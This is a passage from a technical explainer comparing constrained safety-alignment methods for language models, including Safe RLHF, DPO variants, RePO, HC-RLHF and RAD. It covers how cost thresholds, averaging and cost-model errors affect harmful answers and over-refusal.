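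The path of training may also matter, because developers stop before the policy is optimal. Safe RLHF can start with strong pressure to reduce harm and ease off later, while fixed weighting applies the same pressure throughout. Two runs that would eventually reach the same policy can therefore produce different policies when developers stop them early.

Finally, a real network can't represent every distribution over responses. Suppose a network can produce only three policies:

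| Policy | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 1.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −2 |

With a threshold of 0, B is the best choice, but no fixed weight ν selects it. If we ignore the KL penalty, A scores 4 − 2ν, C scores 2ν, and B always scores 1.5. A scores at least 2 when ν is 1 or less, and C does when ν is 1 or more, so B never has the highest score. An unrestricted policy can do better than B by behaving like A half the time and like C the other half, which gives an average reward of 2 at an average cost of 0.

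An adaptive multiplier doesn't reliably find B either, even though the constraint appears to have an advantage here. At each moment, training still favours the policy with the highest reward minus λ times cost, so it moves towards A when λ is below 1 and towards C when λ is above 1. It might stop near B on the way, but this isn't guaranteed. Du and colleagues leave extending their theory to real networks for future work, because the constrained problem can then lose the convexity that such proofs rely on.

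To help separate these explanations, researchers could take the final λ from a Safe RLHF run and hold it constant in a new run with the same KL penalty, value estimates and stopping rule. If the new model did as well, the adaptive method's advantage would be that it finds a good weight. If it did worse, changing λ during training would have helped in some other way.

Du and colleagues' results come close to such a comparison. They trained a model with λ fixed at 2, then continued training it with an adjustable λ, and report a significant improvement after less than an hour. But the second stage also added training and a separate cost model, so the improvement may not be due to the adjustable λ.

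### Retraining without reinforcement learning

If changing the balance means retraining the policy, a cheaper training method makes the balance easier to change. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains a policy on comparisons without reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the ideal policy. With a single reward, that formula rearranges to

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

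The constant $Z$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from another:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)$$

The policy's own probabilities now play the part of the reward model. Training adjusts them until they fit the annotators' choices.

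When preferences are collected separately, no annotator compares responses by reward minus λ times cost. Liu and colleagues' method, constrained DPO, uses trained reward and cost models to generate these comparisons. At λ = 0, the harmful answer and the safe partial answer from the example have combined scores of 2 and 1, so the Bradley–Terry model labels the harmful answer as preferred 73 per cent of the time. This falls to 27 per cent at λ = 0.4 and about 2 per cent at λ = 1. Ordinary DPO then trains the policy on the new labels. The researchers estimate the average cost of the policy's responses, adjust λ and repeat. Every new λ requires a new dataset and another training run, but no further human annotation.

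Liu and colleagues trained on 15,000 BeaverTails comparisons, using a single graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. They then scored five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF, first round) | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
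| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Among the models that meet a cost limit of 0, the one trained at λ = 0.4 has the highest reward. Beaver-v1 was also trained with a limit of 0, but its cost on this test was far below the limit and its reward was low. This doesn't prove that constrained DPO is the better method, because it started from Llama 2 while Beaver-v1 started from an older model. The two constrained DPO rows are a fairer comparison. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.4 raised reward by 1.36 and cost by 8.89, so λ strongly affects the balance.

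Constrained DPO still needs a reward model and a cost model. Du and colleagues' primal-dual DPO (2025) avoids training either. It first runs ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons, which produces a helpful-only policy $\pi_r$. The ideal policy for a given λ is this policy with harmful responses made less likely:

$$\pi_\lambda(y) \propto \pi_r(y)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda\, c(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

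Taking logarithms gives the cost in terms of the two policies, apart from a constant that cancels in comparisons:

$$c(y) = \frac{\beta}{\lambda} \log \frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_\lambda(y)} + \text{constant}$$

Du and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and train the second policy on the harm comparisons. Changing λ requires retraining only this second policy. Developers can also start from a model already trained for helpfulness.

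The method is mathematically guaranteed, with high probability, to bound both how far the final policy's value falls below the best policy's and how far its cost exceeds the limit. These bounds shrink towards zero with more training iterations, more human safety labels and comparisons that cover enough of the possible responses. The proof assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards and costs are bounded, that some policy's cost is strictly below the limit, and that the developer knows a constant related to the largest λ needed. The guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from all the iterations, which mixes policies as in the example with A and C.

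However, the guarantee is of little use for a real language model. The bounds grow with the number of possible prompts and responses, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 different ten-token responses. Du and colleagues also changed the method for their experiments because repeated human feedback is expensive. One version keeps λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the other adjusts it using the cost model released by the Peking University group.

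Du and colleagues trained the fixed version on a single processor with 96 gigabytes of memory, which they say is not enough for Safe RLHF. They scored the results with the Peking group's reward and cost models. On test prompts from the group's dataset, the versions with λ at 2, 3 and 4 beat most other open models but not Beaver-v3. Both versions beat every other model, including Beaver-v3, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

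### Finding the weight before training

Constrained DPO trains a new policy for each λ it tries. One-shot dualisation, a method that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, finds λ first and trains the policy once. It relies on a function that gives the best achievable value at each λ:

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y) - \lambda c(y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big] + \lambda \tau$$

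The inner average covers responses from the reference model, so a developer can estimate it by sampling from that model and scoring the results. The λ that minimises $g$ is the one that matches the threshold τ. In the three-response example with a threshold of 0, $g$ is 1.25 at λ = 0, 0.81 at λ = 0.36 and 1.60 at λ = 1. The minimum is at λ = 0.36, which the adaptive multiplier would also reach, but the developer has found it without training anything.

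Du and colleagues note that Huang and colleagues' guarantee requires the best policy under the learned cost model to meet the real limit, which is hard to verify. The method still needs a trained reward model and a trained cost model.

### Changing the balance when the model answers

Chittepu and colleagues drop the fine-tuning as well. Their method, Lagrangian reward augmentation (LARA), calculates λ in the same way, then uses it to choose among a frozen model's responses. In the most successful version of LARA, the model writes 20 responses to each prompt, the reward and cost models score them, and the user receives the one with the highest value of reward minus λ times cost.

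To find λ, the researchers sampled 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails. Since the expected cost never rises as λ increases, a binary search finds the right value quickly. They repeated the search on 10,000 random resamplings of the data, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the results to be cautious. They tested LARA on versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

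| Cost threshold (Llama) | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | None |

LARA met every achievable threshold, but it could move the average cost by only about one point. It chooses from 20 answers the model has already written, so it can't return one safer than the safest of those. At a threshold of −4.50, the weight on cost (λ) is so high that the choice depends almost entirely on cost.

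On 1,024 test prompts, LARA had the best balance of any method that leaves the model frozen, as measured by the Peking group's scoring models. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a simpler fine-tuning method, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF had the best balance overall. Chittepu and colleagues also used the combined score to guide the choice of each token. These versions scored below the original model on helpfulness, and the link between λ and the threshold is only approximate for them.

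GPT-4o-mini also ranked Safe RLHF first, but its ratings of LARA barely changed whether λ was 0, 0.6 or 2. Chittepu and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. They conclude that it was largely rating overall quality and therefore missed the trade-off. This is plausible, but the scoring models were trained on the same line of annotated data as the models LARA uses to choose. Models trained on that data may register the change in balance more strongly than a reader would.

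LARA suits a developer who wants different balances for different applications, because changing λ takes minutes and doesn't require a separate copy of the model for each. However, the system must generate 20 responses and compute two sets of scores for every reply, so for a heavily used model, one retraining run could easily cost less. With fewer samples, the developer would have to recalculate λ, since a value based on 20 responses would be too aggressive.

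### Who sets the threshold, and in what units?

In all these experiments, the researchers set the threshold themselves. Dai and colleagues introduced it to control the probability of harmful responses. They used a threshold of −3 in both their second and third rounds, but with different cost models, so the two rounds did not necessarily require the same level of safety.

Chittepu and colleagues set the cost threshold at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen. They explain that Llama's average cost was already low, whereas Qwen needed a more permissive limit. The thresholds therefore depended on what each model could achieve, not on a decision about how much harm to accept. The researchers also trained their cost models with the standard comparison loss, which leaves the zero point arbitrary, so whether a threshold is positive or negative doesn't indicate whether the average response is safe.

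Safety labels fix the zero point of the cost scale, but a limit on average cost still doesn't determine the rate of harmful answers. If every response has a cost of −3, annotators should call about 5 per cent of them unsafe. If a quarter of responses have a cost of 6 and the rest −6, the average is also −3, but annotators should call about 25 per cent unsafe. The spread of costs can be very large in practice. Liu and colleagues' model with λ at 0.4 met the limit of 0 with an average cost of −0.58, but its costs had a spread of 16.70. If that figure is a standard deviation and the costs follow a bell curve, nearly half the responses were on the unsafe side of the limit.

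A developer could limit the rate of unsafe responses directly, for example by requiring that annotators label no more than 2 per cent of responses unsafe. Training directly on this yes-or-no outcome would lose the information about severity that makes the cost model useful. To avoid this, the developer could train models at several cost thresholds, have annotators label a sample of each model's responses, and keep the most helpful model that meets the 2 per cent limit.

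About 750 labels would be enough to estimate a rate near 2 per cent to within one percentage point. Dai and colleagues estimate that their annotators earned between 7.02 and 9.09 dollars an hour. At five minutes per label, the wages for one model would come to less than 600 dollars, compared with the 70,000 dollars the team spent on annotation. The result would still depend on the annotators' definition of harm and on the prompts in the sample, but people who have never seen the cost model could understand and debate the limit.

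## Why can a model meet the safety constraint and still give harmful answers?

In the earlier example with three possible responses, the model meets a cost threshold of 0 while giving the harmful answer about 26 per cent of the time. The harmful answer has a cost of 4, so it adds about 1.06 to the average cost. The safe partial answer (58 per cent) lowers the average by 0.58 and the refusal (16 per cent) lowers it by 0.48, which brings it to zero. Training has worked as designed, because the harmful answer has the highest reward and the best policy under the constraint gives it as often as the limit allows.

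A model can also meet the constraint when very safe answers to some prompts offset unsafe answers to others. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation" and describes a model that answers one prompt with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint although its second answer is unsafe.

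A very negative cost does not mean that a response has prevented harm, which makes averaging costs across responses harder to defend. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a cost of −3 already means only about a 5 per cent chance that an annotator would call the response unsafe. Lowering that cost to −10 removes little risk but reduces the total cost by 7. This offsets an increase in another response's cost from −2 to 5, which raises that response's chance of being labelled unsafe from 12 to 99 per cent.

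### Stricter thresholds

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold, as Dai and colleagues did when they moved it from 0 to −3 after the first round of Safe RLHF. In the three-response example, this works well at first:

| Cost threshold | Harmful answer | Safe partial answer | Refusal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 58% | 16% | 0.95 |
| −1 | 10% | 63% | 26% | 0.58 |
| −1.95 | 0.9% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0.02 |
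| −2.76 | under 0.01% | 12% | 88% | −0.76 |

Lowering the threshold from 0 to −1 cuts harmful answers by more than half and makes the safe partial answer slightly more common. Lowering it beyond about −2 mainly replaces safe answers with refusals.

The protection a threshold gives also depends on how low costs can go. If 15 per cent of a model's responses had a cost of −20, the lowest value on Dai and colleagues' plots, the other 85 per cent could lie just above zero and the average would still be about −3. Training is unlikely to produce such an extreme case, but the threshold alone doesn't rule it out.

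### Counting only positive costs

Peng and colleagues' remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), gives no credit for costs below zero. It replaces each cost $c$ with $\max(c, 0)$ before averaging:

$$\text{average reward} - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} - \lambda \cdot \text{average of } \max(c, 0)$$

In the two-prompt case, the rectified costs are 0 and 5, so the average is 2.5 instead of −2.5. This average can be zero only if every response is safe.

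The rectified penalty also removes the incentive to refuse when a safe answer is available. In the three-response example, an ordinary cost penalty with λ = 1 reduces the probability of the harmful answer to 0.9 per cent but makes the refusal as likely as the safe partial answer. With the rectified penalty, a λ of about 1.39 gives the same 0.9 per cent, but the model chooses the safe partial answer 87 per cent of the time and refuses 12 per cent of the time. The average reward is 0.77 instead of 0.02. The refusal's lower cost no longer makes it more likely, so the choice between the two safe responses depends on their rewards and on the reference model.

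During training, RePO classes each response in a batch as safe or unsafe by whether its cost exceeds zero. It optimizes reward alone on the safe responses and a combination of reward and cost on the unsafe ones. After each step, the multiplier λ rises in proportion to the batch's average rectified cost, which counts negative costs as zero, so λ never falls, unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF.

Peng and colleagues prove that their problem is equivalent to requiring a cost of zero or less for every response, the ideal goal that Dai and colleagues stated and then abandoned. No ordinary language model can fully meet this requirement, so λ could rise indefinitely, and Peng and colleagues therefore cap it. Once λ reaches the cap, RePO is fixed weighting applied only to positive costs.

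One experiment started with a model whose average cost already met the threshold, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint didn't make the model safer, but training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, a variant of direct preference optimisation that trains for safety and helpfulness in sequence. It shows the change in average reward from the starting model, the average cost, and the share of responses that the cost model and GPT-4 classified as safe.

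| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
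| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

In the Safe RLHF result for Llama, responses with low costs clearly offset unsafe ones in the average. The average cost of −6.92 would meet even a threshold of −3, but the same cost model classified 23 per cent of the responses as unsafe.

RePO produced the largest share of safe responses for both models without lowering reward below the starting point. On Llama, it gained 2.74 points less reward than SACPO, but SACPO didn't meet even the ordinary constraint on average cost, which stayed above zero.

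RePO may do better partly because it pushes harder to lower costs overall. Its average cost on Llama was 5.5 points lower than Safe RLHF's, and a stricter threshold for Safe RLHF might have closed some of that gap. Running Safe RLHF with a threshold near −12 would show whether ignoring negative costs helps at the same average cost. The Alpaca comparison is less controlled, because it used Safe RLHF and SACPO models that other groups had trained and released.

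### A fixed penalty on the average

The fixed penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* looks similar to RePO's but takes the average before it discards negative values:

$$\text{average reward} - \lambda \max(\text{average cost} - d,\ 0)$$

Here $d$ is the cost limit. If $d$ is zero and two responses have costs of −10 and 5, the average cost is −2.5 and the penalty is zero. The researchers say that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)" because a limit on every possible response would make training brittle. A low-cost response can therefore still offset a harmful one.

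Increasing the penalty doesn't change this. In the three-response example with a limit of zero, the optimal multiplier is about 0.36, so at any fixed λ above that, the penalty for exceeding the limit outweighs the gain. But there is no penalty below the limit, so the best policy is the same at λ = 1 as at λ = 20, and it gives the harmful answer 26 per cent of the time.

The paper's theorem concerns how far the average cost can exceed the limit. Suppose that no reward is larger in size than $R_{\max}$. If λ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the best policy under the penalty has an average cost of at most $d + \varepsilon$, and its average reward is at least as high as that of the best policy within the limit. The argument for the first part runs as follows:

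1. A policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε pays a penalty larger than $R_{\max}$, so its total score is below zero.
2. The best policy within the limit pays no penalty, so its total score is its average reward.
3. If that reward is zero or more, the first policy can't be the best.

The third step holds only if the average reward is non-negative, a condition the theorem doesn't state. Scores from a reward model trained on comparisons can easily be negative. If they can go as low as $-R_{\max}$, λ must be twice as large to give the same bound.

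The bound is also loose at practical settings. The researchers used λ = 20 and a cost model that scores each response between 0 and 1. If rewards reached 10, the theorem would allow the average cost to exceed the limit by 0.5, or half the scale. And the theorem describes the best possible policy, which training may not find.

Scoring cost from 0 to 1 limits how much a very safe response can offset harmful ones. But an average cost of 0.4 could still mean that two in five responses have a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 0. The published settings list limits of −0.4 and −0.5, which costs between 0 and 1 can never meet. If the minus signs aren't a mistake, the penalty never switched off and the method amounted to fixed weighting.

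Even so, the new objective improved safety in the researchers' tests. Human evaluators judged responses to the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a collection of requests designed to get past a model's safeguards. They rated 57 per cent of responses safe after standard Safe RLHF, and 67.5 per cent when only the objective was changed. With the researchers' own cost model, the same change raised the share of safe responses from 71 to 91.5 per cent, and the share that were both safe and helpful from 64.5 to 85.5 per cent.

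Since the penalty still lets safe responses offset harmful ones, these gains probably come from something else, such as stronger or steadier pressure to lower cost. In practice, the algorithm calculates the average cost of each small batch, so a few harmful responses can trigger a large correction even if the model meets the limit overall. This may explain why a λ of 30 moved all the plotted responses into the safe region but left many with low rewards, although in theory raising λ beyond a certain point should make no difference.

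The paper also has a method for choosing among finished responses that prevents safe answers to some prompts from offsetting harmful answers to others. The model writes ten candidates, and the system selects the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for that candidate's own excess cost. On 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the selected responses safe, compared with 49 when the researchers applied the procedure to Safe RLHF. The two systems used different policies, so the selection method doesn't account for the whole difference.

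### High-confidence constraints

Developers estimate the average cost from a sample of responses, so a model can appear to meet the limit because the sample happened to be favourable, especially if the developers used the same prompts for training. Chittepu and colleagues address this problem with high-confidence RLHF (HC-RLHF), the method that beat Safe RLHF in their GPT-4 comparisons.

HC-RLHF sets some prompts aside before training. Afterwards, the trained model answers $m$ of these held-out prompts, and a one-sided t-test gives an upper estimate of its true average cost:

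$$U = \bar{c} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average cost in the sample, $s$ is the standard deviation, and $t$ depends on the chosen error rate δ. If $U$ is at or below the threshold, HC-RLHF returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the original model.

Liu and colleagues' constrained DPO model has an average cost of −0.58 and a spread of 16.70. If the spread is a standard deviation and δ is 0.1, $t$ is about 1.28. With 1,000 held-out responses, $U$ is then about 0.10, and the model fails the test at a threshold of 0. With 2,000, $U$ is about −0.10 and it passes. The larger sample makes the average more certain, but nearly half the responses could still be unsafe.

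Under the theorem, HC-RLHF has at most a δ probability of returning a model whose true average cost is above the threshold. This probability refers to repeated runs of the whole procedure. "No Solution Found" counts as safe, so a procedure that rejected every model would satisfy the guarantee. When δ is 0.1, the guarantee doesn't mean that 90 per cent of responses are safe, or that a model that passes has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples.

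HC-RLHF's training stage does more than its final test to limit how far very safe responses can offset harmful ones. To make the model likely to pass the test, training limits the average cost plus $K$ times the standard deviation. With δ at 0.1, a batch of 64 responses and 4,000 held-out prompts, its formula gives a $K$ of about 0.69. Two responses with costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, with a standard deviation of 7.5, so they would score about 2.7 and break a limit of zero. Two responses that both cost −2.5 would meet it. However, the standard deviation also penalises unusually safe responses, and the penalty weakens as the samples grow because $K$ shrinks.

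To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with 1,000 training prompts, a threshold of 0 and δ at 0.1. Every model passed the test, and none exceeded the threshold on a large separate dataset. If the runs were independent, 30 successes would put the failure rate below about 9.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, just under the 10 per cent limit set by δ. But the researchers resampled the training data for each run, so the runs weren't fully independent.

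In a comparison on Llama 3.2 3B at five thresholds, HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both met thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. The comparison used a single run at each threshold, so it can't show how often either method fails.

The cost model scored 97 to 99 per cent of HC-RLHF's responses at or below zero across three base models, but it was trained without safety labels to set its zero point.

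### Limits on the whole distribution

A more direct approach is to constrain the whole distribution of costs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares the costs of the new model's responses with those of the reference model. Suppose 100 costs from each model are sorted from lowest to highest. If the new model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at any position, the new model is at least as safe throughout the distribution. This relationship is called first-order stochastic dominance.

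RAD doesn't enforce this condition strictly. It adds up the improvements across positions and requires the total to reach a target κ:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q),\ 0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

$Q(q)$ is the cost at position $q$ in the sorted list, so $Q(0.9)$ is the cost that 90 per cent of responses don't exceed. The function $w$ sets the weight of each position.

If every position counts equally, the constraint is weaker than a limit on the average cost, because it leaves out positions where the new model got worse. Suppose half of the reference model's responses have a cost of −5 and half have a cost of 5, and the new model's costs are −25 and 8. The first half improved by 20, which contributes 10 to the total and meets a κ of 10. The harmful half got worse by 3, but this doesn't count against the total. The average cost fell from 0 to −8.5, so the new model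 would have failed a limit of −10 on the average.

Chittepu and colleagues therefore guarantee the full improvement only if the new model is no worse at any position. They say this condition is typically nearly met near the end of training.

RAD becomes more useful with weights that emphasise the highest costs. One option is to count only the worst 10 per cent of responses and target their average cost, a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). Lower-cost responses can then offset harmful ones only within that worst tenth. In the three-response example, the reference model gives the harmful answer a third of the time, so its worst tenth has an average cost of 4. Requiring an improvement of 4 lowers this average to 0. If safe partial answers fill the rest of the worst tenth, the new model can give the harmful answer at most 2 per cent of the time, because it takes eight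 responses with a cost of −1 to offset two with a cost of 4. If the model otherwise only refuses, at a cost of −3, the limit rises to about 4 per cent.

One experiment compared RAD (κ = 10) with Safe RLHF (threshold = −10) on Qwen2.5-3B. Each version was trained three times, and the cost model classified the responses.

| Method | Safe responses | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
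| Starting model | 55% | Lower |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | Similar |
| RAD, weight near the 90 per cent position | 88% | Lower |
| RAD, worst 10 per cent only | 97% | Lower |
| RAD, weights rising exponentially | 96% | Similar |

With equal weights, RAD did not improve on Safe RLHF, as the algebra would suggest. The version that counted only the worst 10 per cent gave fewer unsafe responses than Safe RLHF despite a higher average cost, so average cost and the number of unsafe responses can move in opposite directions. That version lost some helpfulness. The version with exponentially rising weights was nearly as safe without that loss. RAD also used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm from Safe RLHF, so the constraint may not explain every difference.

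The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the version with exponential weights less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28 per cent of comparisons and more harmful in 20 per cent. For the version that counted only the worst 10 per cent, the figures were 29 and 25 per cent, and results varied enough between runs that this difference could be due to chance.

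### Guarantees about a learned score

All these methods control the learned cost on a sample of prompts. HC-RLHF's probabilistic guarantee applies only if users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, and it would hold even if the cost model rated dangerous answers as safe. RePO and RAD can reduce the number of responses with high costs, but they cannot detect a harmful response that the cost model gives a low cost.

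Peng and colleagues' cost model rated 96 per cent of the RePO-trained Alpaca model's responses safe. GPT-4 rated 72 per cent safe, but it judged responses to a largely different set of prompts. The 24-point difference could therefore reflect errors in the cost model, harder prompts or stricter judging by GPT-4.

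## What happens when the cost model is wrong?

The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds of Safe RLHF ranked 70.44 per cent of test pairs correctly and matched 85.83 per cent of the annotators' safety labels. The practical effect of an error rate of about 14 per cent in labelling safety depends on how many responses are harmful.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses and 2.45 per cent of them are harmful, the rate annotators found for Beaver-v3. Suppose also that the cost model misclassifies 14.17 per cent of the harmful responses and the same share of the safe ones.

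| | Flagged as unsafe | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 21.0 | 3.5 | 24.5 |
| Safe | 138.2 | 837.3 | 975.5 |
| Total | 159.3 | 840.7 | 1,000 |

Only about 21 of the 159 flagged responses are harmful, and the cost model misses three or four other harmful responses. A developer who blocked every flagged response would also block about 138 harmless ones.

The real errors may not split so evenly, because Dai and colleagues report only the overall accuracy. Some of the apparent errors will be mistakes in the labels. But accuracy fell after the first round, from 95.62 per cent to 84.54 per cent in the second and 85.88 per cent in the third. By the third round, only about 11 per cent of the annotated responses were unsafe. If the test data had the same mix, a cost model that rated every response safe would have matched about 89 per cent of the labels. High accuracy is therefore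 weak evidence that a cost model can pick out rare harmful responses.

The ranking figure is less worrying than it looks because annotators agreed with one another on only 66.53 per cent of the first round's safety comparisons. A cost model could therefore hardly match their choices much more than 70 per cent of the time.

### What each kind of error does to training

The earlier example with three possible responses shows how the two kinds of error affect a policy. The harmful answer has a true cost of 4, the safe partial answer −1 and the refusal −3. The table shows the ideal policy at a cost threshold of 0 when the cost model gets one of these costs wrong.

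| Cost model's error | λ | Harmful answer | Safe partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 26% | 58% | 16% |
| Rates the safe partial answer 2 | 0.53 | 24% | 26% | 50% |
| Rates the harmful answer −1 | 0 | 71% | 26% | 4% |

The cost model's false alarm about the partial answer triples the share of refusals and barely reduces harmful answers. Refusals now have to offset the partial answer's apparent cost as well as the harmful answer's real cost, so λ rises until the model refuses half the time.

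When the cost model misses harm, the error does more damage than a false alarm and is harder to notice. The measured average cost is −1.07, well below the threshold, so λ falls to zero and training maximises reward alone, even though the true average cost is 2.46. The developer could not detect this from the training record, because every cost in it comes from the same cost model.

### Does the cost model react to keywords?

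*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that false alarms are common because Safe RLHF's cost model responds to alarming words rather than to meaning. In one example, a user writing a book asks how a character could pick a lock to escape from jail. The chatbot replies that nobody can do it without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scores this reply 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while the paper's own cost model scores it 0.05. Another reply refuses to help someone trick their way into government databases and calls the practice "dangerous and unethical". Safe RLHF's model scores it 0.70, and the paper's model scores it 0.35.

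The examples show false alarms, but they don't show that particular words caused them. Removing "dangerous" and "unethical" from the refusal and scoring it again would have tested this. The scores are also close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. If 0.80 is a raw cost, it means a 69 per cent chance that an annotator would call the reply unsafe. If it is already a probability, it corresponds to a raw cost of about 1.4, on a scale that runs from −20 to 20 in Dai and colleagues' plots.

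The larger comparisons look much worse for Safe RLHF. The researchers' own cost model is a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to classify single responses as safe or unsafe, without any ranking. The XSTest rows are scores from 0 to 1, and the other rows are counts of responses.

| Test | Safe RLHF's cost model | The researchers' cost model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF policy | 94 passed, 8 of them unsafe | 786 passed, 72 of them unsafe |
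| 1,000 responses from the researchers' policy | 230 passed, 13 of them unsafe | 898 passed, 56 of them unsafe |
| XSTest, responses from a Safe RLHF policy | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| XSTest, responses from the researchers' policy | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| 466 safe responses from Safe RLHF's test data | 44 passed | 444 passed |
| 534 unsafe responses from Safe RLHF's test data | 0 passed | 8 passed |

The last two rows together give Safe RLHF's cost model an accuracy of 57.8 per cent, whereas Dai and colleagues report 84 to 96 per cent. All 422 errors are false alarms, which is the pattern a misplaced cut-off would produce. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* puts the cut-off at 0 when it discusses Safe RLHF's costs and at 0.5 when it discusses its own, which run from 0 to 1. Raw costs and probabilities need different cut-offs, so using the wrong one could cause many false alarms.

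The first row is also odd because Safe RLHF's cost model rejected 906 of 1,000 responses from a policy trained to score as safe under that kind of model, whereas most of Beaver-v3's responses fell on the safe side in Dai and colleagues' plots. The prompts came from the researchers' own collection, which includes many attempts to provoke harm. This is unlikely to explain so large a reversal, because a human expert judged at least 714 of the responses safe.

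Besides having a misplaced cut-off, the cost model seems to have ranked the responses poorly. If it had ranked them well and only set the cut-off too strictly, the 94 responses it passed should have been unusually safe. The expert judged 8.5 per cent of them unsafe, almost the same as the 9.2 per cent among the 786 that the researchers' model passed, though an estimate from only 94 responses is rough. A fairer test would count how often each cost model scores an unsafe response higher than a safe one, because that count doesn't depend on a cut-off.

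The XSTest scores need careful reading too. The researchers had policies answer 250 harmless prompts and 200 dangerous ones, then calculated

$$0.7 \times \frac{\text{correct non-refusals}}{250} + 0.3 \times \frac{\text{correct refusals}}{200}$$

On the Safe RLHF policy's responses, Safe RLHF's cost model had 18 correct non-refusals and 14 correct refusals. If flagging counted as correct on dangerous prompts, a cost model that flags nearly everything would do well on them. The 14 therefore suggests that "correct" means rating the response safe, whether it answers a harmless prompt or refuses a dangerous one. On that reading, a cost model that passed every response would score a perfect 1. The human judges scored 0.89 and 0.92, below the researchers' cost model on both sets, so its 0.96 may include responses that it passed and the humans did not.

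The other tests favour the researchers' cost model in subtler ways. Its training and test data come from the same collection of about 3,680 examples, and one expert wrote and labelled about 2,280 of them. The labels strictly treat any information that could assist wrongdoing as unsafe, whatever the user intends. One reply that a human labelled unsafe suggested how citizens in a dystopian story might smuggle messages past surveillance. Safe RLHF's annotators used a different guide, so some disagreements reflect different definitions of harm. A further claim of 98 per cent accuracy is based on one error in 48 examples, so the true accuracy could be as low as 89 per cent.

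Keyword sensitivity is therefore plausible but unproven. The evidence does show that a cost model can fail badly when researchers apply it to new text with a cut-off they haven't checked against labels for that text.

### Does ranking overwhelm the safety labels?

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also offers a structural explanation for the false alarms. Five responses to a prompt make ten pairs to rank but have only five safety labels, and 50 responses make 1,225 pairs but have only 50 labels. According to the paper, the ranking therefore outweighs the labels and can push the cost of a safe response above zero just because another response is safer.

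This would be a serious flaw if training counted each label only once. But the loss in Dai and colleagues' paper averages over pairs of responses and includes both responses' labels in each pair, so training counts a response's label once for every pair it belongs to. There are always two label terms for each ranking term. Five responses give 10 ranking terms and 20 label terms, and 50 responses give 1,225 and 2,450.

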